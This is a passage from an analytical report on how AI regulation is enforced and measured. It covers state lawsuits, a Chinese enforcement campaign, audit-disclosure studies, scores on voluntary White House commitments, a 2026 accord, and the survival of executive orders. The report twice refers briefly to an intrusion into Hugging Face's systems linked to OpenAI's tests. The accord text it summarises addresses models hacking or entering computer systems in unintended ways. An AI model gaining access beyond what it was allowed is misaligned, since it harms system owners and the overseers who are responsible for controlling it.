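The case stopped before a court ruled on any of this. On the day the Justice Department asked to join, Weiser and xAI jointly proposed a freeze under which he would not enforce the act. Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the judge approved both requests within hours and suspended the deadlines. The act was not yet in force and was due to take effect on June 30. Legislators later repealed the disputed rules on discrimination, which leaves a court little to decide in the original case. A list of judgments would omit this case, even though it took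 xAI only 15 days to secure the freeze on enforcement.

The law firm Proskauer described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, called it consistent with that order, but this does not establish that the task force handled the case. The department did not rely on preemption, which would have been difficult to argue because Congress has passed no general AI statute.

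The equal protection argument is of limited use to frontier developers because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no rules on discrimination. The compelled speech claim could matter more, because both acts require companies to publish safety frameworks. A ruling for xAI on that claim would have threatened both acts, but the freeze leaves their legal position no clearer than before.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to block the law. In both states a company sued first and the department joined later. Joining such a suit is easier for the department than starting one against California, and neither intervention shows that the department is ready to challenge a frontier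 safety law.

### A Chinese campaign

Chinese regulators often enforce in campaigns, with a theme, a start date and an enforcement total at the end. On April 30, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted AI products and their makers, for problems such as unregistered services, poorly managed training data and missing content labels. The second targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating others.

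On June 20, less than two months after the launch, the regulator reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. No Western authority has produced numbers like these for AI. They are good evidence that the regulator has the staff and the will to police AI services used by the public.

The Chinese campaign's figures are poor evidence about frontier models. The 3,500 products included small apps and chatbots built on other companies' models, and the regulator didn't say how many products it inspected, so nobody can calculate a violation rate. "Acted against" could also mean anything from a warning to removal. The total isn't comparable with the EU's zero fines, because the Commission is asking a few dozen developers how they control severe risks, while the Chinese campaign mostly concerned illegal content,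 unregistered services and misuse. Campaigns also make yearly figures jump. A drop after the summer of 2025 could mean that companies had started to comply or that inspectors had moved on to another theme.

### Why there may be few cases

A small number of cases has at least three possible explanations: companies obey the law, the authority cannot find or pursue violations, or it would rather not. A simple formula separates them:

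cases = breaches × share detected × share pursued

The three authorities below, with invented figures, each bring one case a year.

| Explanation | Breaches | Share detected | Share pursued | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good compliance | 2 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Weak capacity | 20 | 5% | 100% | 1 |
| Reluctance | 20 | 50% | 10% | 1 |

Estimating breaches requires someone other than the company to check its conduct. Researchers can compare a developer's published framework with what it did at each release, as the Midas Project tried to do, but outsiders see only part of that conduct. For example, OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate the hack, but Mission Local reported that the agreed scope left out whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate. Independent audits would provide better evidence, but SB 53 does not require them. A narrow definition can also keep the number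 of breaches low, as with the hack.

The share of violations an authority detects depends on its staff, technical skill and sources of information. It helps to record who discovered each violation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests, and the state learned of it later. If victims and journalists discovered most of the known incidents, the authority is probably missing others that nobody outside the company noticed. A steady flow of reports from employees would be a better sign.

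An authority's reluctance to enforce is easiest to see when it already has the evidence. Useful indicators include how many complaints it receives, how long it takes to close them, whether it gives reasons, and which companies it targets. An authority that fines small companies for paperwork but never opens a case against a large one probably has enough staff but is reluctant to pursue large companies.

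In California, the suit against OpenAI makes general reluctance an unlikely explanation, although Bonta may still be unwilling to test SB 53 itself. Detecting violations looks like the bigger problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and the state verifies their claims. Ten months after the act took effect, the report still treated basic matters as choices for the state, including how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

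From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, and the attorney general must do the same for warnings from employees. If employees send many warnings but companies report almost no incidents, weak detection or narrow definitions will be a more likely explanation than good compliance. If both numbers are close to zero, readers will be able to conclude much less, because employees may not know whom to tell.

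The most useful evidence about the EU will be what the AI Office does with the answers it has received. Evaluating a model would show that the office has the technical staff, and opening formal proceedings against a large provider would show some willingness to take a political risk. The Commission reportedly found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered inadequate. If it found a provider's answers inadequate too and then took no further step for a year, reluctance would become the more likely explanation for its inaction.

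## Studies of how companies responded

Enforcement records cover the few companies that an authority pursued. To learn whether a rule changed what other companies do, researchers have to study the companies themselves. It is hard to attribute a company's behavior to the rule, though, because the company may comply for its own reasons.

Six AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. If all six do, the promise may be the reason, but a count of auditors the following January couldn't separate its effect from other possible causes. Illinois legislators have passed a bill that calls for yearly outside audits, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to bring in outside evaluators. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack might also make any board want an independent opinion. Some of the six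 were working with evaluators such as METR long before the promise.

### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

The simplest design compares companies before and after a rule takes effect. Its results mix the rule's effects with those of anything else that changed in the same period. It can also miss companies that respond before the rule takes effect. If a developer rewrote its safety framework in the three months between the signing of SB 53 and its start date, the new framework would count as part of the "before" period.

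A second design compares companies that a rule covers with companies that it doesn't, on the same date. Both groups face the same news and the same market, but they may differ in other ways. Developers above SB 53's revenue threshold have more lawyers and safety staff than start-ups, and would probably publish more than start-ups even without the law.

A difference-in-differences estimate combines the two designs:

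effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose a disclosure law covers 10 large developers but not 20 small ones. Researchers record how many publish risk assessments with their new models.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (10 companies) | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) | +30 points |
| Uncovered (20 companies) | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | +15 points |

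The estimated effect is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 30 points, and a comparison of the two groups after the law would have given 45.

The estimate assumes that without the law both groups would have risen by the same number of points. Data from several earlier years can make this assumption more or less believable but can't prove it. The estimate will also be too low if small developers copied what the law had made normal. If 5 of the uncovered group's 15 points came from such copying, the true effect on the covered group was 20 points.

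Studies of frontier AI also have very few companies to examine, a problem that better statistics won't solve. In the example, 15 points is one and a half companies, so a single developer's decision could remove most of the effect.

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler design, audits of public disclosures. These audits check companies item by item, much as Stanford's researchers checked agencies against executive orders. An audit can measure compliance at one date, but without a comparison it can't show what caused that compliance.

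### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software rather than frontier models, but it gave researchers an early chance to study how a duty to publish AI audits works in practice. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results, and notify applicants that the tool is being used. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

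Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for these documents as a job seeker would. The 391 employers in the sample were drawn at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on job sites. The researchers then checked every document the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about any the students had missed.

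They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Only 11 employers had posted both.

The 95 per cent of employers with no visible report did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves how much weight their tools get. An employer with no visible report may use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, have posted the report deep in its website, or have ignored its duty. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

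One employer replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. It therefore had no report to post, so the count includes it in the same group as an employer that had never heard of the law, even though the law had changed its conduct more than that of an employer that only posted a report.

The sample also contains a rough comparison group, the 124 employers with no open jobs in the city at the time. Four of them (3 per cent) had posted an audit report, against 14 of the 267 that were hiring there (5 per cent). That two-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The division between the groups is also imperfect, since an employer with no vacancy in October may have had one in July.

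The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and by a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but employers had a reason to, because a low ratio could be used against them in a discrimination case.

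The number of problems found also depends on how thoroughly someone looks. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

SB 53 has a milder version of the same weakness, because if a company's framework is missing, it may be violating the law or its models may be below the compute threshold.

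### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

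Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which required 480 scoring decisions across the companies. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored each case independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. If both scorers awarded points about as often as the final average, they would agree on half the cases by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the commitment to "advancing privacy".

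The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 received no points. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The lower figure must be right. There are three indicators, three companies met two of them, and the other two companies that received points can have met only one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

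The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling audio and images, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. A point can be equally misleading, because Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

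The scores are decent evidence of what companies were willing to document, but weak evidence that the commitments caused any of it, since the study has no baseline from before the signing and includes no companies that refused to sign. The automated part of the search also covered actions "since the beginning of 2023", six months before the first companies signed.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, a gap that hints at what a baseline might have shown. The first group's two-month head start can't explain much of it, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information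 with the government.

### Safety frameworks, SB 53 and the EU code

A framework that a developer publishes under SB 53 may differ little from one it already had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, well before the law, so it is more useful to ask whether the documents improved.

Lily Stelling and colleagues provide a baseline in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would accept.

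Researchers could score the 2026 versions in the same way. Cohere, Naver and G42 could serve as a small comparison group, because they were among the 12 companies and, by outside estimates, had trained no model above SB 53's compute threshold by July 2026. If the large American developers' scores improved and those three companies' scores did not, SB 53 would be a plausible cause. The EU's rules would be another, because they began to apply to many of the same companies a few months earlier. No such before-and-after study appears to have come out by early December 2026.

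The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they meet the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from the start of August 2025, included 26 companies that accepted the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. There were no large Chinese developers on the list.

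Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe.

Comparing the code's signatories with Meta would not measure the effect of the AI Act, because the Act binds Meta just as much. Meta only has to show its compliance in some other way. The comparison would not cleanly measure the effect of the code either, since companies probably signed partly because they already did most of what it requires. Outsiders also see less than they do in California, because signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where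 that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

The newest set of promises began with Meta, one of the companies that made them. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch for technology executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

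Trump signed the accord with executives from six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. At least one company blog counts seven signatories, perhaps because it includes Trump. Mascellino listed Musk's company in September as xAI, while the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year. The accord's title also varies between sources, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A tracker that matched names automatically could record the accord as two agreements or count a seventh company.

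Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Each signatory promised four layers of control over its frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
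2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that someone deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry out the steps regardless. The accord contains no penalties, and at first it had no dates. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

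The dates came on December 3, after the six companies met the White House task force on AI, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. In the statement, as Reuters reported it in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), the companies "committed" to having minimum standards in place but only "will aim" to have a board committee meet. A company whose committee first meets in March would therefore miss the target but arguably not break a commitment.

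### Evidence that the companies kept the accord

A press release would satisfy most of the five items Stan listed from the White House statement. The last two columns of the table suggest what an observer could look for.

| Deadline | Promise | Minimal evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Internal team to monitor model safety | The company names a team | Its founding date, its staff, and its power to delay a release |
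| December 31, 2026 | External auditor | The auditor's name | The scope of the contract, access to logs and staff, and a right to publish |
| December 31, 2026 | Roadmap for technical controls | A published roadmap | Specific controls with dates that outsiders can check later |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards | A statement that they exist | The text, and the auditor's confirmation that staff follow it |
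| January 31, 2027 | Board committee meeting (an aim) | The date of the meeting | The members' names, their independence, and what they ordered the company to fix |

The auditor's right to publish deserves the most attention. New York's employers could pay for an audit and withhold an unfavourable result, and the accord, as reported, has no clause to stop AI companies from doing the same. Six clean audit summaries in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the models are safe. A published audit that found a fault, followed by a delayed release or a documented repair, would be far more convincing.

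Incident reports could also help. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. But better monitoring finds more incidents, so a rise in reports during 2027 could mean that the first layer of controls had started to work.

### Whether voluntary commitments change conduct

Timing is part of the evidence that such promises affect what companies do. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only three of them had already published one by then. By late 2025, 12 companies had, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and several others had released theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit. General pressure for safety is unlikely to have produced that cluster of dates, so the promise very probably affected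 when companies published, and perhaps whether some of them did.

Employees can also cite a public promise when they argue with their managers, and outsiders can measure the company against it. The promise may gain some legal force, since an attorney general can treat a false assurance about safety as a deceptive business practice.

Companies may instead promise what they already do or can do cheaply. The 2023 scores fit this explanation well. The early signatories scored highest, every company met the indicators that help to sell products, and most had no public evidence of securing model weights, which is expensive. The accord also fits, because one of the companies it binds drafted it. OpenAI has had an independent board committee on safety since 2024, so the fourth layer may require little of it beyond a meeting.

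Commitments are also useful to companies even when they change nothing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists the fact that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments" among the building blocks of a federal system. The average score of 53 per cent suggests that companies don't always carry out the commitments they adopt.

The evidence so far supports the first view for publishing documents and the second for taking expensive actions. Companies published frameworks because they had promised to, but the frameworks scored 35 per cent at best. Nobody has shown that a voluntary commitment made a frontier developer delay a profitable release or pay for security it would otherwise have skipped. Such effects would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of proof is only moderate evidence that they don't happen.

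The accord offers a better test than the 2023 commitments did, because two large developers, Microsoft and Amazon, attended the lunch but did not sign. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73 per cent and Amazon 67 per cent, close to the average of 71 per cent for the five signatories they also scored, so the two companies are a reasonable, though tiny, comparison group. If Nvidia or SpaceX has a board committee by January 31 that did not exist in September, and Microsoft and Amazon make no similar change, the accord will probably be part of the reason. If all eight companies have new auditors by the summer, the Hugging Face hack, the lawsuits and the new state laws will explain the change at least as well as the accord does.

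## Records of repeal, delay and replacement

The end of an executive order, regulation or statute is usually recorded in a document, unlike the end of a voluntary commitment. But the document's date may be months or years before or after people stopped following the rule.

| Ending | How it happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | A president cancels an earlier order with a new one | Order 14110, January 2025 |
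| New rulemaking | An agency issues a rule that removes its old one | The export rule on AI chips and model weights, November 2026 |
| Repeal or amendment | A legislature changes its own statute | Colorado's AI Act, May 2026 |
| Postponement | Lawmakers move the date on which duties begin | The EU's duties for high-risk AI, July 2026 |
| Court ruling | A judge annuls a rule or blocks its enforcement | The court-approved freeze on Colorado's act, April 2026 |
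| Neglect | Officials stop applying a text that is still in force | The same export rule, from May 2025 |

The end of a policy is hardest to date when the policy is neglected. Neglect can also affect one part of a text while the rest remains active, as happened with the regulatory plans that Order 13859 called for.

### How long executive orders last

Political scientists have far more data on executive orders than anyone has on AI laws. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, examined revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, methods for studying how long things last. Its main model, a Cox model, compares the orders in force at a given time and estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the risk of revocation.

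Some of those features are fixed when the president signs. For example, a president facing a Congress held by the other party may write a more moderate order, which gives successors less reason to cancel it. Others change over time, above all who is president. An order should be more likely to be cancelled when someone with opposing views takes office. Thrower found support for both parts of the theory.

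Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, later rechecked the data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors made little difference, but most of the political effects could come out positive, negative or too uncertain to call, depending on which control variables they included. The most stable result was that disagreement between the president who signed an order and a later one makes revocation more likely.

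A count of revocations can be misleading. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked over 360 orders at once, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described the orders as obsolete or inactive, so revoking them changed hardly any policy.

Lowande and Poznansky extended the data to 2021. By then, presidents had revoked about 1,600 of some 6,500 orders, or 25 per cent. An order had roughly an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

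One proposed explanation is that some orders have results that are hard to undo. When a president sells land or moves staff, a successor gains little by cancelling the order. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of such orders and 30 per cent of the rest. The second group includes orders that set up task forces or ask for recommendations, as well as most of the commands in AI orders.

Presidents can change an order without revoking it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of when presidents alter earlier orders, presidents had changed half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and "superseded" 9 per cent, with some orders counted in more than one category. "Superseded" has no settled meaning, and a superseded order may be almost unchanged or completely replaced. A tracker should therefore compare the old and new texts instead of copying the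 label.

The three main AI orders before 2025 are a small test of these ideas. Donald Trump signed Orders 13859 and 13960 in 2019 and 2020, and Joe Biden signed Order 14110 in 2023, each when the other party controlled the House of Representatives. Each president's successor came from the other party. Biden left both of Trump's orders in place, while Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office. Policy disagreement probably explains the difference, since all three orders were signed under divided government. Trump's early orders promoted AI research and trustworthy use by agencies, which Biden also wanted, whereas the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Order 14110.

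### What outlasted Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, from October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025. Trump revoked it through Order 14148, which also cancelled other Biden policies. By then agencies had met or missed most of its dated tasks. Because revocation could not undo a published report, it mainly affected continuing work, and the results there were mixed.

In a second order in January 2025, Trump told OMB to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and OMB replaced both in April. GAO found in July 2025 that agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, so a list of documents that showed only two repeals would leave out a requirement that continued. Agencies also had to publish AI strategies and follow new guidance on contracts, so the replacements added work as well as removing it.

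The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in June 2026 that the center had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. That testing began under Biden. The firm expected the center's staff to play a meaningful part in the reviews under Trump's Order 14409, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

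The continued agreements are good evidence that the government kept access to models and people who can test them, but weaker evidence that it kept the same policy, because an agency can run the same test and report the results to different people, or look for different dangers.

The requirement that companies report on their largest models was not replaced, since Trump asked only for voluntary access in Order 14409. That requirement depended on a president who wanted it. The parts that lasted had some support besides Biden's signature, since companies had agreed to the tests and OMB could issue new guidance on chief AI officers.

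GAO still listed both of Trump's earlier orders as sources of current requirements in July 2025, after two changes of party in the White House. One of them, Order 13960, included a duty to keep AI inventories. Congress wrote a similar duty into statute in December 2022, so revoking the order after that would not have ended the requirement.

### The chip export rule and its two endings

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

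On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced the rule's "rescission" in a press release and told its staff not to enforce it. On the web page, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one. A tracker entry of "repealed, May 2025" would have correctly shown that enforcement had stopped but misstated the rule's legal status. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce told GAO that it had only started the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

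GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that members can vote to cancel it. Commerce argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the policy applied to every exporter and so had effectively suspended the licence requirements, whatever form the announcement took.

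Exporters need to know whether a rule has been repealed or is only unenforced, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. A company that shipped chips in reliance on the press release could have faced scrutiny later, although the firm noted that the administration had not changed its policy.

Commerce tried to complete the repeal with a final rule that it sent to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 but withdrew in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). This time the official announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, did not mention the repeal.

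The announcement was about new export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. A tracker that recorded the repeal only as deregulation would omit the controls that Commerce tightened in the same document.

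The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for 675 days, but Commerce stopped enforcing it after 120, two days before most companies had to comply. The 675-day figure is right for a study of legal texts but not for a study of what companies had to do, because the rule required almost nothing of them in practice.

### Postponement in Colorado and the EU

Colorado's AI Act ended before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it before its start date in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the start to June 2026. A working group then looked for a compromise.

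On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, lists the main rights. People must be told when such a tool is used, and after an unfavourable decision they can ask for more information, correct wrong data and request a human review. If a decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination law, the developer and the company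 using the tool share liability according to fault.

Most developers of general chatbots can stay outside the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It excludes a conversational system if nobody markets or intends it for the decisions the act covers and its terms of use forbid that use. The right to human review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Observers could record this history in several ways. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the bill as repealing significant parts of Colorado's AI act and delaying it further. Legally, the bill repealed and reenacted the same part of the state's statutes. A database organised by bill number would show one law ending and another starting, while one organised by section number would show a single law that changed. Either method is defensible, but only if the tracker applies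 it to other states too.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines, which companies needed before they could be expected to comply.

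The same amendment made other parts of the AI Act stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, and the Council of the EU said the prohibitions cover AI-generated sexual images made without consent. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026. An observer of frontier AI who read only that Brussels had "delayed the AI Act" would have wrongly expected a pause that month.

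The reason for a delay is more informative than its length. Colorado first postponed its act by about five months and eventually repealed it. Legislators disagreed about what the act should require, which a later date could not settle. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, and they are still law. It gave missing standards as its reason, so publishing the standards would remove the main argument for another delay. Another postponement after that would be a much stronger sign of retreat.

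### Survival analysis with six AI actions

Averaging the lifetimes of AI policies that have ended makes government action look more fragile than it is, because it leaves out every policy still in force. For Order 14110, the diffusion rule and Colorado's act, that average is about 20 months.

Survival analysis keeps the unfinished cases. Each counts for as long as someone has confirmed that it was in force and then leaves the calculation, which statisticians call censoring. Accounting for censoring can change a study's conclusion. *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*, a study of when US agencies end, describes how the researcher Carpenter reanalysed older data this way and argued that older agencies are not necessarily more likely to be terminated.

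The table follows each text from signature or entry into force. Trump's two early orders stop at July 2025, when GAO last listed them.

| Action | Start | Last observation | Months | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 | No |
| Order 14110 | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 | Yes |
| Diffusion rule | January 2025 | November 2026 | 22 | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 | Yes |
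| Order 13960 | December 2020 | July 2025 | 55 | No |
| Order 13859 | February 2019 | July 2025 | 77 | No |

The Kaplan–Meier method updates the estimated chance of survival each time an action ends:

new estimate = old estimate × (1 − actions ending now ÷ actions still under observation)

The estimate starts at 100 per cent. The Omnibus drops out after four months without changing it, which leaves five actions under observation.

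- At 15 months, one of five ends: 100% × 4/5 = 80%.
- At 22 months, one of four ends: 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 24 months, one of three ends: 60% × 2/3 = 40%.

The estimated chance that such an action survives two years is 40 per cent. Dividing the three survivors by six would give 50 per cent, but only by treating the Omnibus as if it had already lasted two years.

The result is very uncertain. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 75 per cent, and dropping Trump's two early orders would reduce the estimate to zero. The result also depends on what counts as an ending. Counting the diffusion rule as ended when Commerce stopped enforcing it lowers the estimate at 18 months from 80 to 63 per cent.

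The sample has problems that a wider interval would not fix. These six actions are included because they are well known, and policies often become well known by being repealed. They also come from different governments and have different legal force, so 40 per cent is not the survival rate of any single population. The cases are not independent either. Trump's return to office led to the end of both Order 14110 and the diffusion rule, so those two endings are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

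The example supports only the rough conclusion that some prominent AI policies end within two years while others last through changes of party. The record of thousands of earlier orders is a better starting point for estimating whether Order 14409 will survive the next president. It suggests a roughly 11 to 15 per cent chance of revocation during the next full term. The chance is probably higher for this order, because most of the earlier ones attracted much less attention than AI does now.

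## Pending bills and forecasts of new law

Legislators propose far more bills than they pass, so anyone forecasting what governments will require of AI developers next year has to judge which pending bills have a real chance of passing.

Forecasters usually start with the share of past bills that became law. John Nay, in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), counted nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (about 3.6 per cent) became law. The rate has since fallen. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, lists 274 enacted laws among some 19,300 bills and resolutions from 2023 and 2024, or 1.4 per cent. Excluding resolutions that could not become law raises this to a little under 2 per cent, close to Stanford HAI's figure for AI-related bills in 2024. These rates exclude small bills that Congress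 folds into larger ones.

Nay also built a model to forecast which bills would pass. For new bills, context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted passage better than the wording did. Once legislators had revised a bill, its latest text became the better predictor. Using both text and context always gave the best predictions.

### Signs that a bill might pass

Sponsors from both parties matter because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will need Republican votes to do either.

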